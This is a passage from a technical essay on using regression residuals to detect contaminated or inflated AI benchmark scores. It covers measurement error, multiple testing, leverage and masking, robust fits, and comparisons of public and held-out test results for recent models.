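Among models with the same benchmark score, the average residual is still zero. The drift appears when we group models by something else related to ability, such as their developer. Suppose one developer's models average 80 on the benchmark and another's average 60, λ is 0.8 within each group, and we compare two models that both scored 70. The stronger developer's model was probably unlucky, and its expected ability is 80 − 0.8 × 10 = 72. The other was probably lucky, and its expected ability is 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68. On an equally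 hard second test, the stronger developer's model should score about four points higher, so the other model's benchmark score will look inflated. *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*, a 1942 paper by the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike, shows that when researchers match people from two populations that differ, regression alone produces systematic differences between the matched groups.

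An errors-in-variables fit corrects the slope by allowing for errors in both scores. If we know the size of the benchmark's errors, we can divide the fitted slope by λ. Deming regression, another version, needs only the ratio of the two error variances. When the variances are equal, it minimizes the sum of squared perpendicular distances to the line instead of vertical ones. Matching scores by rank, as ConStat does, also avoids much of the flattening.

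Deming regression assumes that all the scatter is measurement error, so if much of it comes from uneven skills, the corrected line may be worse than the ordinary one. The correction is for comparing groups that differ in ability. It isn't needed to predict the score of another model from the same population whose benchmark score is just as noisy, because the ordinary line already gives the right average.

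### Over- and underachievement

Educational psychologists argued for decades about the same kind of residual. They predicted school results from intelligence tests and called children who did worse than predicted "underachievers" and those who did better "overachievers". The practice continues in *Child mental health problems as a risk factor for academic underachievement*, which regresses achievement on IQ, finds that IQ explains 41 percent of the variance, and treats negative residuals as underachievement.

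Thorndike criticized these concepts in a 1963 book, arguing that many things determine school results and that no single predictor covers them all, as Gillies (2008) recounts in *Educational potential, underachievement, and cultural pluralism*. A child may therefore fall below the line only because the prediction left something out. Thorndike's own definition, quoted by Gorard and Smith (2003) in *What is 'Underachievement at School'*, is achievement below the best forecast from several predictors. Gorard and Smith point out that under this definition underachievers cannot have anything in common, because any shared factor would go into the forecast and the children would no longer be below it. Similarly, most of the apparent robustness of CLIP models vanished once researchers added a second original test as a predictor.

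Measurement error can even create underachievers where none exist. Ziegler, Ziegler and Stoeger (2012), in *Shortcomings of the IQ-based construct of Underachievement*, assumed that every pupil achieves exactly what their potential allows. They used realistic figures for reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error: 0.85 for an IQ test and 0.55 for school marks. The gap between the two standardized scores then has a standard deviation of

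√(2 − 0.85 − 0.55) ≈ 0.77.

Under a common definition, pupils are underachievers if their achievement is more than one standard deviation below their potential. Almost 10 percent of all pupils would meet that definition purely by chance.

AI benchmarks are usually more reliable than school marks, but residuals are less reliable than the scores used to calculate them. As Shepard notes in *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method*, much of what two tests reliably measure is shared and cancels out in the difference, while the errors of both remain. If each test has a reliability of 0.95 and their correlation is 0.9, only 5 percent of the variance in either score is error, but about half of the variance in the residuals is. A strong correlation makes a large residual more surprising, but most of the small residuals may still be noise.

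Shepard assessed a method for finding children with learning disabilities by flagging the 10 percent whose achievement was furthest below the prediction, so it flags about the same share of children however many have a disability. She considered it the best numerical method available but "seriously deficient" on its own, and probably wrong about most of the children it flagged. She proposed requiring the same discrepancy on another pair of tests, taken at another time. Repeating only one of the two tests isn't enough, because the other score may have caused the discrepancy by chance. For AI models, a new comparison test should therefore come with a new measurement of the benchmark score, at least from fresh runs and preferably on held-out benchmark questions.

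### When the two directions disagree

Suppose that the comparison test in the example with λ = 0.8 is as noisy as the benchmark. A model whose ability is ten points above average, and which has no luck on either test, scores ten points above average on both. The regression of comparison scores on benchmark scores predicts +8, so the residual is +2 and the model seems to have ability that the benchmark missed. The regression of benchmark scores on comparison scores also predicts +8, so the inflation estimate is +2 and the benchmark score seems too high. These readings contradict each other, and both are wrong because the benchmark score matches the model's ability.

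This happens because each fit pulls its predictions toward the average. The slope for predicting *y* from *x* times the slope for predicting *x* from *y* equals the squared correlation. In the five-model example that is 0.98, so the two lines nearly coincide on a plot. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 0.49, and the lines form a wide wedge on each side of the average. Any model inside the wedge gets contradictory readings from the two fits. Uneven skills widen the wedge just as measurement error does, so longer tests won't necessarily close it.

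Researchers should choose the direction of the regression based on their question, before they see which models it favors. To test whether a benchmark score is too high for what a model does elsewhere, they should predict the benchmark score. They should still fit the other line as a check. If a model is outside the wedge, with a negative residual and a positive inflation estimate, its score at least looks inflated under both regressions.

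### Many models, few families

A 95 percent range leaves out one ordinary model in twenty. If researchers test 40 clean, unrelated models, they should expect two false flags, and the chance of at least one is 87 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of models tested. With 40 models, the p-value must be below 0.125 percent, which requires a residual of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. Models A and B would still be flagged if they were the only two new models. If somebody had picked them out of ten, the threshold would be 0.5 percent and neither would be flagged.

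The count of tests should include those that never reached the final report. A researcher who tries one clean model on ten unrelated comparison measures has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant residual. Shepard warned against testing a child repeatedly until a discrepancy appears, and said that a single discrepancy after several normal results counts against the diagnosis.

Many models also share a base model, training data or a developer, so they tend to deviate from the regression line together. Suppose the 40 clean models are really ten groups of four near-copies. The expected number of false flags is still two, but they now come in groups of four. There is a 60 percent chance that no models are flagged, and otherwise at least four are. Four flagged models from one developer could therefore look like a pattern when they reflect a single chance deviation.

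Relatedness makes the line less certain as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula from survey research, the design effect:

1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. Dividing the number of models by this gives a rough number of independent ones. Standard corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups to work well. According to *GYROval*, which treats each model as a group of related answers, comparisons of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time when the stated rate is 5 percent.

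### Thirty-four frontier models

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* has most of these problems. It predicts science scores from coding scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.72. The labels "reasoning-rich" and "coding-rich" apply from five points off the line, and a distance of over ten points triggers an "excursion alert", meant to prompt a closer look.

The study's 95 percent prediction interval is ±16.2 points, much wider than the ten-point alert threshold. Eight of the 34 models are more than ten points from the line. If the residuals followed a normal distribution with the study's typical error of 8.2 points, we would expect 7.6 such models, so ordinary scatter would produce about as many alerts. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, at −26.2, is outside the interval.

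Even ±16.2 is slightly too narrow, because it is just 1.96 times the typical error. The full formula gives about ±17.6 near the average and more toward the ends of the range. The study also understates the uncertainty of the slope. It describes 0.513 ± 0.08 as a 95 percent interval, but its own scores give about ±0.18, and 0.08 is close to one standard error.

Luck with the questions accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the residuals, but it can still put a model just past the five-point limit for the labels. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and SWE-bench Verified has 500, so for a typical recent model the sampling error of the residual is at most about ±5.3 points. Much of the remaining variance could well be specialization, as the study says. Some comes from differences in test settings, since developers reported most of the scores themselves. For example, GPT-5.4 appears twice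 with the same coding score, but using more computation to answer raised its science score by 7.8 points.

The direction of the fit matters a great deal at this correlation. Refitting the study's scores to predict coding from science gives

SWE = 1.02 × GPQA − 16.4.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | Science score minus prediction | Coding score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
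| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.6 | 41.0 | −26.2 | +15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.8 | 66.2 | +11.2 | −34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | −13.1 | +20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 91.3 | +3.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 53.6 | −9.8 | −5.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is better at science than its coding score predicts and better at coding than its science score predicts. Nine other models also score above both predictions, while GPT-4o scores below both. Reversing the regression also changes which model is the outlier. The 95 percent range is then about ±25 points or wider, so Claude 3.5 Haiku falls inside it and DeepSeek-V2.5 is the only model outside.

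The 34 models are far from independent. They come from ten developers, and 18 of them are from OpenAI or Anthropic, which the study lists as a limitation. Seven of Anthropic's eight models are below the line, and eight of OpenAI's ten are above it. The residuals suggest a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.25 between models from the same developer. With an average of 3.4 models per developer, the design effect is about 1.6, so the 34 models provide about as much information as 21 unrelated ones. When the study left out one developer at a time and predicted its models' scores from the rest, the average error was 9.2 points overall and 12.4 for Anthropic. An error of ten points is therefore normal for a developer whose models weren't used to fit the line.

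*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* also interprets changes from one release to the next. Anthropic's models fell far below the line three times and came back with the next release each time, which the paper takes as a sign that the cause was a reversible choice late in training. But extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones anyway. If successive residuals were unrelated, with an average of zero and a typical size of 8.2 points, the residual following one of −13.1 would be higher about 94 percent of the time. DeepSeek's residuals fell steadily over four releases, from +11.2 to −4.7, and the paper infers a lasting change in how the company trains its models. Four unrelated numbers would be in falling order one time in 24, so the decline is suggestive but not strong evidence when there are several developers to look at.

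As further support, the study reports that five later models all fell within its prediction interval. That test is easy to pass because the interval is 32 points wide, and one of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores as GLM-5, which was already in the fit. All five are within three points of the regression line. Recent models are much closer to the line than older ones, so a single interval for all of them is too wide for the newest.

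This makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 more interesting than the interval suggests. Its residual of −13.1 is ordinary for the whole set, but the other 16 models with coding scores above 74 are all within seven points of the line. It also looks better at coding than at science whichever score is regressed on the other. It may be specialized, or its coding score may be inflated. But its science score is 9.3 points below that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a difference in settings could account for much of that gap. Running both models on GPQA Diamond with the same settings would be an inexpensive first check.

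## What if the models that set the line are contaminated too?

The prediction intervals in the last section assume that the reference models' scores are not inflated, which nobody can guarantee. Reference models are usually well-known and public, and their developers trained them on much the same internet text and tracked the same benchmarks.

### Inflation that every model shares

Take the five reference models of the running example and add 10 points of inflation to each benchmark score, leaving the comparison scores alone. Reference 1 moves from 50 to 60, Reference 5 moves from 90 to 100, and the fitted line becomes

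comparison = benchmark − 30.

The intercept has moved from −20 to −30, but the residuals are still +2, −2, 0, −2 and +2. Five inflated models produce exactly the same regression as five clean models taking a comparison test that is 10 points harder.

The new line also changes other models' residuals. Model B's residual shrinks from −15 to −5. A clean model that scores 75 on the benchmark and 55 on the comparison measure was on the original line, but is now 10 points above it. It is above the line only because it lacks the inflation that the reference models share, but it seems to have ability that the benchmark missed.

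Recht and colleagues admitted that their rebuilt image tests had the same weakness, since they would not have noticed if tuning had raised every model's score equally. Shihab and colleagues similarly point out that in any contamination audit, an auditor can relabel any behavior as clean if nothing restricts what clean behavior can look like.

To detect shared inflation, we need to know where the line should be without relying on the models. GSM1k partly meets this condition. People found it about as hard as GSM8K, so a drop shared by every model would be visible. Most pairs of tests have no such outside check.

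### Leverage and masking

Now suppose that only Reference 5 is inflated, so that it moves from (90, 72) to (100, 72). Its residual depends heavily on which models set the line:

| Models used to fit the line | Slope | Predicted comparison score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original models | 1.00 | 80.0 | −8.0 |
| The other four models | 0.90 | 76.0 | −4.0 |
| All five, including the inflated one | 0.82 | 73.1 | −1.1 |

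The residual from the original line is −8 instead of −10 because Reference 5 started two points above that line. Including the inflated model in the fit pulls the line down toward that model and removes almost all of its residual.

How hard a model pulls depends on its leverage, which for a straight line is

1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*,

the same two terms that widen a prediction interval, with *x* now the benchmark score of a model in the fit. Here the average *x̄* is 72 and the sum of squared distances *S* is 1,480, so the inflated model's leverage is 0.2 + 784/1,480, or 0.73. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explains, this is the share of a model's own score that goes into its prediction. If its comparison score fell by 10 points, the line would follow it down by 7.3. Its residual is therefore only 27 percent of what it would be if the model were left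 out of the fit: 0.27 × (−4.0) ≈ −1.1.

Leverage is highest for models far from the average benchmark score. Inflation raises that score, so a strong model gains leverage by being inflated.

Statisticians call this effect masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example using the temperature and brightness of 47 stars. Most of the stars follow an upward trend, but four giant stars pull the least-squares line so far that it slopes downward. The giants' residuals are then no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so a search for large residuals would miss them.

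The reverse error is swamping, where a distorted line makes ordinary points look unusual. With all five models in the fit, Reference 2 has the largest residual, −2.1, even though it is clean. The inflated model also tilts the line, lowering it at the top of the range and raising it at the bottom. A clean model outside the fit with scores of 40 and 20 would have been on the original line, but it is 3.6 points below the new one and looks slightly inflated. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) demonstrates both masking and swamping in simulated data.

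An inflated model near the middle of the range has little leverage, but it can still hide other inflated models. Suppose Reference 3 is inflated, moving from (70, 50) to (80, 50). Its residual of −7.4 is easy to see, but the typical residual rises from 2.3 to 5.5 points, which makes the prediction intervals much wider. Model B's residual goes from −15 with an interval of ±8.8 to −12.0 with an interval of ±20.3, so B no longer looks unusual.

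### Leaving a model out of its own line

The simplest remedy is to refit the line for each model using only the others. This works well when the remaining models determine the line accurately. For the inflated Reference 3, it gives a residual of −10, the full amount of inflation. Penn State's *Studentized Residuals* has a four-point example in which one point has an actual value of 2.1, but the line fitted to the other three predicts 16.1.

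It works less well at the edge of the range. Without Reference 5, the line has to extend 20 points beyond the highest remaining benchmark score. Small differences among the other four models have lowered its slope to 0.9, so the residual is only −4.0 instead of −8, well inside the 95 percent prediction interval of ±14.3 points there. Even a residual of −8 would not have been significant with the original five models, because five are too few to detect inflation of this size at the edge. Their interval at a benchmark score of 100 is about ±10.7.

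The problem is bigger if several reference models are inflated together. Suppose References 4 and 5 both gain 10 points, moving to (90, 58) and (100, 72). If we leave out Reference 5, Reference 4 still lowers the line, so Reference 5 gets a residual of +5.8 and seems to have hidden ability despite its 10 points of inflation. Leaving out both models makes its residual negative again, at −4.0, but we would have to know which two to remove. With 20 reference models, there are 190 possible pairs and 15,504 groups of five.

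Models with the same developer or base model may share training data, so it makes sense to leave them out together. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, they left out only that model, so several other Mistral models still helped determine the curve. ConStat flagged Mistral 7B anyway, but if the other Mistral models' scores were similarly inflated, its estimate of the inflation was too low.

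Removing suspicious models will also remove some clean ones that were unlucky or have unusual skills, so the remaining models will vary less than ordinary models do. Dekoninck and colleagues kept Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B to avoid more false positives in later tests, although they thought it highly likely that both were contaminated on several benchmarks.

### Robust regression

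Robust methods try to fit the majority of the points and let the rest have large residuals. One of them, least trimmed squares, chooses the line that minimizes

*r*²₍₁₎ + *r*²₍₂₎ + … + *r*²₍*h*₎,

where the terms are the squared residuals in order from smallest to largest, and *h* is the number of points that count. The remaining points don't affect the total, however far away they are. In the star example, this line follows the upward trend and leaves the four giants far from it.

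Such methods need more than a handful of models. If we apply least trimmed squares to the five reference models with Reference 5 inflated, and keep four points, it discards Reference 2. The squared residuals of the other four then total 4, compared with 6 if Reference 5 is discarded. The method selects models only by how closely they fit a line, and here the inflated model happens to line up better with the other three than Reference 2 does.

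More reference models would help with that, but not with inflation in most of them. As Rousseeuw and Hubert explain, no robust method can withstand more than about 50 percent bad data, because the clean points have to be the majority. If 12 of 20 reference models have scores inflated by about 10 points, a robust line will tend to follow those 12, and the eight clean models will appear above it. A robust fit is also less precise than least squares when all the points are clean and the errors follow a normal distribution.

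A point far from a robust line can still be correct. The giant stars were measured correctly, but they were a different kind of star. A robust fit likewise only identifies models to investigate.

### A frozen line

Another option is to fit the line only to models from before the suspected inflation began, then judge later models against it. If every new model then gains 10 points of inflation, each one falls 10 points further below the line. A line refitted to the new models would hide this.

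Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used older models in a similar way, which let them see the lead that newer models as a group had gained from practice with the test format. A line fitted only to the newer models would have hidden most of that lead.

However, a frozen line can make real progress look like inflation. Progress is harmless if it raises both scores in the old proportion, because it moves a model along the line. But suppose a new training method makes models better at the benchmark's tasks by 15 points and at the comparison tasks by only 5. A model that used to score 70 on the benchmark and 50 on the comparison tasks now scores 85 and 55. The frozen line predicts a comparison score of 65, so the residual is −10, even if all of the improvement is real. Ten points of inflation on the benchmark and 5 points of real progress on both tests would produce the same scores.

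Real progress can also move models off the line in the other direction. CLIP was far above the line for models trained on ImageNet, partly because it had learned from different images. We can use a frozen line to detect that the relationship between the scores has changed, but we need other evidence to find out why.

Old models that certainly never saw a benchmark's questions are also often too weak to be useful as references. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-2 can only help fix the bottom of the line. Judging today's models would then require extending the line far beyond the scores used to fit it.

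A clean reference set can also become outdated. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a later web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. The old models' scores remain valid, but an updated version of a reference model has to be checked for contamination before it replaces the old one.

### DualEval's planted successes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested how much a clean reference helps. They worked with residuals for single answers instead of whole-benchmark scores. Eighteen leading models answered questions in coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each model the team estimated an ability θ, and for each question a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, which controls how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

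*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

and the residual is

(*y* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The team adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) A correct answer with a predicted probability of 10 percent has a residual of +3. If the predicted probability was 90 percent, the residual is only about +0.3.

The team then planted false successes by changing some of the weak models' wrong answers to hard questions into correct ones. They did this at rates from 0.5 to 5 percent and repeated each experiment five times. The clean-reference detector calculated residuals from abilities and difficulties estimated before the changes, while the other detector used estimates from the corrupted data.

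The team compared the detectors by AUROC and AUPRC, which both measure how well the residuals rank planted answers above ordinary ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted answer has a higher residual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are planted, and recall is the share of planted answers that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. Guessing gives an AUPRC close to the share of all answers that are planted.

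AUPRC is stricter than AUROC when planted answers are rare. Suppose that 54 of 5,400 answers are planted, and that a detector ranks 54 ordinary answers first, then all the planted ones, then everything else. Its AUROC is 0.99, because each planted answer ranks above 99 percent of the ordinary ones. Its AUPRC is only about 0.31, because the top 54 answers on its list are all false alarms.

On tests with right and wrong answers, the clean-reference detector had an AUROC above 0.995 and an AUPRC between 0.80 and 0.99. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences had scored the responses, and the team also planted unusually high scores for poor ones. On these responses, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98, but the AUPRC was 0.28 to 0.83.

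The detector fitted to the corrupted data did better than guessing in every condition, but was less sensitive. Each false success helps mask itself by raising the model's estimated ability and lowering the question's estimated difficulty, which makes the success look less surprising. Li and colleagues therefore recommend keeping clean copies of benchmark results and the estimates based on them.

These results are probably better than an auditor could expect in practice. The planted successes were among the least likely, which are the easiest to find with residuals. A strong model that has memorized questions it could probably have solved anyway would stand out much less. The clean reference also included the same 18 models, with their true answers to the same questions. For a new model, an auditor can reuse old difficulty estimates but has to estimate ability from the new model's answers,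 and a large leak would raise that estimate. If every model has seen a question, the question will look easy, and no single success will have a large residual.

The original data may not have been clean either. Li and colleagues found several surprising successes that they hadn't planted. GPT-4.1, which ranked 16th of 18 in mathematics, correctly continued a number sequence although its predicted chance of doing so was only 4 percent. Similar sequences are common in online puzzle collections, so the model may have seen this one. But it could also have guessed correctly from the four options, which the formula doesn't account for. Li and colleagues treat such answers only as candidates for further checks.

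### Is ConStat only more conservative?

Dekoninck and colleagues argue that contaminated reference models "will only make our test more conservative", meaning less likely to flag clean models. If some reference models have inflated benchmark scores, they raise the expected benchmark score, which lowers the inflation estimate for any other model.

For exact matching by rank, the argument is correct as long as only benchmark scores are inflated. If some scores in a list rise and none fall, the score at each rank after sorting is at least as high as before. Contamination in the models that set the line therefore can't lower any expected benchmark score, so it can't make a clean model look inflated.

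But ConStat also draws a smooth curve near the matched scores, and raising one point can lower a smooth curve elsewhere. This is clearest when the smoothing is so strong that the curve is nearly straight. In the running example, raising Reference 5's benchmark score from 90 to 100 tilts the prediction line, so the expected benchmark score rises by 6.8 points for a model with a comparison score of 72 but falls by 1.9 points for a model with a comparison score of 32. A clean model with a comparison score of 32 then gets a false inflation estimate of about 1.9 points. ConStat's random guesser and its flexible curve should limit this error, but its simulations don't show by how much, because they included no contaminated reference models.

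The argument fails more seriously if contamination has raised the reference models' comparison scores. Suppose that all five have seen the comparison test and gain 10 points on it, while their benchmark scores are sound. The line becomes comparison = benchmark − 10, and a model that has seen neither test falls 10 points below it. ConStat would count those 10 points as inflation of that model's benchmark score. The risk is much greater when the comparison test is an older public benchmark such as MathQA than when its questions are new.

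*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a similar problem in a price dataset to which an automatic detector had added false events. The false events raised one statistic from 0.068 to 0.082 but lowered another, calculated from the same prices, from 0.79 to 0.48. The paper concludes that researchers can't assume contaminated data makes their estimates conservative, because the direction of the error depends on the method.

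Even when ConStat's argument holds, a conservative test misses more inflation. If the reference models share 10 points of inflation, Model B's inflation estimate falls from +15 to +5, which is close to ConStat's usual margin of error on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that they measure inflation only relative to the reference models, and argue that this is enough for choosing between models. That is reasonable if all the models have about the same inflation, since their order doesn't change. But someone using the best model's score to predict how well it will do on new problems would still overestimate it by 10 points.

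## What do public and private tests show about recent models?

A release date can partly replace a clean reference set, because a model that came out before an exam cannot have trained on its questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this to look for inflated scores on the 2025 AIME competition. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, with both on the logit scale:

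logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × *N*.

*N* is 1 for models that came out after February 6, 2025, the dividing date for the exam, and 0 for earlier ones. So γ measures how much better the later models did on AIME, on average, than earlier models with the same MATH-500 score. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaked MATH-500 questions could have affected both groups, but leaked AIME questions could have helped only the later models.

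Across 90 models, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflation but say they cannot rule out modest effects. If their test was two-sided, the estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and its 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no inflation to more than twice the estimated amount.

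The test is also weak evidence about any single model. If 45 of the models were released after the exam and leaked questions raised one model's score by one unit on the logit scale, enough to take it from 50 to 73 percent, γ would rise by only about 0.02. Some of the later models may also have finished training before the exam, which would pull γ further toward zero.

Even a significant γ would not have identified the cause. Developers were improving their models' step-by-step reasoning at the time, which may help more on a hard exam like AIME than on MATH-500, where many models were already close to the maximum score. Measurement error in the MATH-500 scores would also raise γ if the later models are more able as a group. Conversely, if the later models' MATH-500 scores are more inflated, the regression line predicts AIME scores that are too high for them, which hides some real inflation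 on AIME.

### One extreme outlier

The same study uses a version of the frozen line. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates a boundary that 98 percent of open-weight models with a given amount of training compute should score below. It fits the boundary to models from one period and checks it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, too many later models scored above it.

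In a second fit, which uses model size and date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Leaked problems, practice on similar problems and real progress in mathematics could all have contributed to the rise on MATH Level 5, and a fit based on compute or model size cannot separate their effects.

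Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model, stands out much more clearly. It scored 83 percent on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36 and 8 percent. Those gaps are far too large to come from luck with the questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce a training method that works broadly, whereas an isolated high score can come from overfitting or leaked questions. The model's name suggests that its maker was aiming at benchmarks.

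### Months behind on public and private tests

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to lag further behind closed models when the test is private. In a 2026 analysis, the best open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed models on nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

The analysts divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five points, and measured the lag between the first closed model to pass each step and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those steps gave a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis has about 110 lags, but many come from the same pair of models, so they are far from independent.

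These are lags in time, not residuals. The logic is close to ConStat's, with release dates in place of percentiles. Suppose that an open-weight model matches the closed models of five months ago on public tests and those of nine months ago on private tests. It is then four months of progress behind a closed model with the same public scores on the private tests. If the best closed score on a private test rises by one point a month, the residual is −4; at three points a month, it is −12. The lag alone doesn't give the size of the residual or show which open-weight models are responsible.

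The private tests also differ from the public ones in content. They include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning problems and long tasks for agents, while many of the public ones consist of exam questions. The lag was largest in the category the analysts call reasoning, where all three benchmarks are private. An open-weight model could therefore have uninflated scores on every public test and still lag further behind on the private ones because it is weaker at what they measure.

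Errors in how open-weight models are hosted could also widen the private lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside companies that promise not to store the data. A bug in a company's setup can lower scores slightly without evaluators noticing. It would not affect closed models, which run on their developers' own services.

Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's evaluators send its abstract puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services. If this access inflated closed models' private scores, it would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

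Using the first model to pass each step adds a bias from luck. Suppose that three closed models and one open-weight model, all equally able, take a test on which each score has a standard error of 3 points. The best closed score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If scores rise by one point a month, this creates an apparent lag of two and a half months. This bias would exaggerate the contrast between private and public tests if evaluators left more open-weight models out of the private ones. The analysts tried to exclude steps where a missing model would have changed the result, but this required judgment, and they left most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7.

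Developers reported many of the scores on older public benchmarks, including about 70 percent of those on GSM8K. Epoch AI checked developers' scores on GPQA Diamond by running one model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, and on average they were 0.7 points higher. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check could easily have missed one developer exaggerating by a few points. It also doesn't test for contamination, since a model that has memorized the questions will do well no matter who runs it.

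The size of the lag also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average on its general index of ability between January and May 2026. By this measure, an open-weight model has caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Lags from separate studies are therefore hard to compare, but the same definition applies to both sides of the contrast between public and private tests. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and considers it plausible that their developers work harder to raise public scores.

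### DeepSeek V4 Pro

A better comparison would have one evaluator run all the models on both public and private tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It used nine benchmarks and describes two as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, its own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The other is a part of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

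The table shows the percentage scores on seven of the nine benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of hacking challenges, FrontierScience of olympiad and research questions, and OTIS-AIME of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
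| FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Held out | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held out | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks but trails it by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out ones. Inflated public scores could explain this pattern, but DeepSeek also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. (CAISI estimated that DeepSeek score from a subset of the challenges.) The three benchmarks with the largest gaps require long work with software or unfamiliar puzzles, so a weakness in those skills would also explain the pattern.

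GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, is an even better comparison because its scores on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are almost the same as DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's SWE-bench score is inflated, GPT-5.4 mini's is probably inflated by about as much. Alternatively, the two models may have the same uneven skills. We can't extend the comparison to ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems affected GPT-5.4 mini's run.

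CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method for estimating students' abilities from their exam answers. Its formula is DualEval's with the same sharpness for every question, so the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty. CAISI converts θ to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 800 (give or take 28), GPT-5.4 mini 749, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. Claude Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over DeepSeek roughly triples its odds of success, so it should succeed about 76 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

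CAISI concludes from these ratings that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro close to models released only two months before it. The difference between these lags doesn't measure contamination, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and a developer can make a model look better by reporting its strongest subjects, even if every score is sound. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Its rating also combines public and held-out tests, so inflation on the public ones would raise the rating and make the lag look shorter than it is.

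### GLM-5.2 and the scatter among American models

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another open-weight Chinese model. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

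The two evaluations together include five American models with scores on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, enough for a rough regression. The least-squares line through them is

PortBench = 1.78 × SWE-bench Verified − 81.6.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | −7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | +15.7 |
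| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | −12.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (not in the fit) | 73.6 | 43.8 | −5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (not in the fit) | 75.3 | 41.7 | −10.5 |

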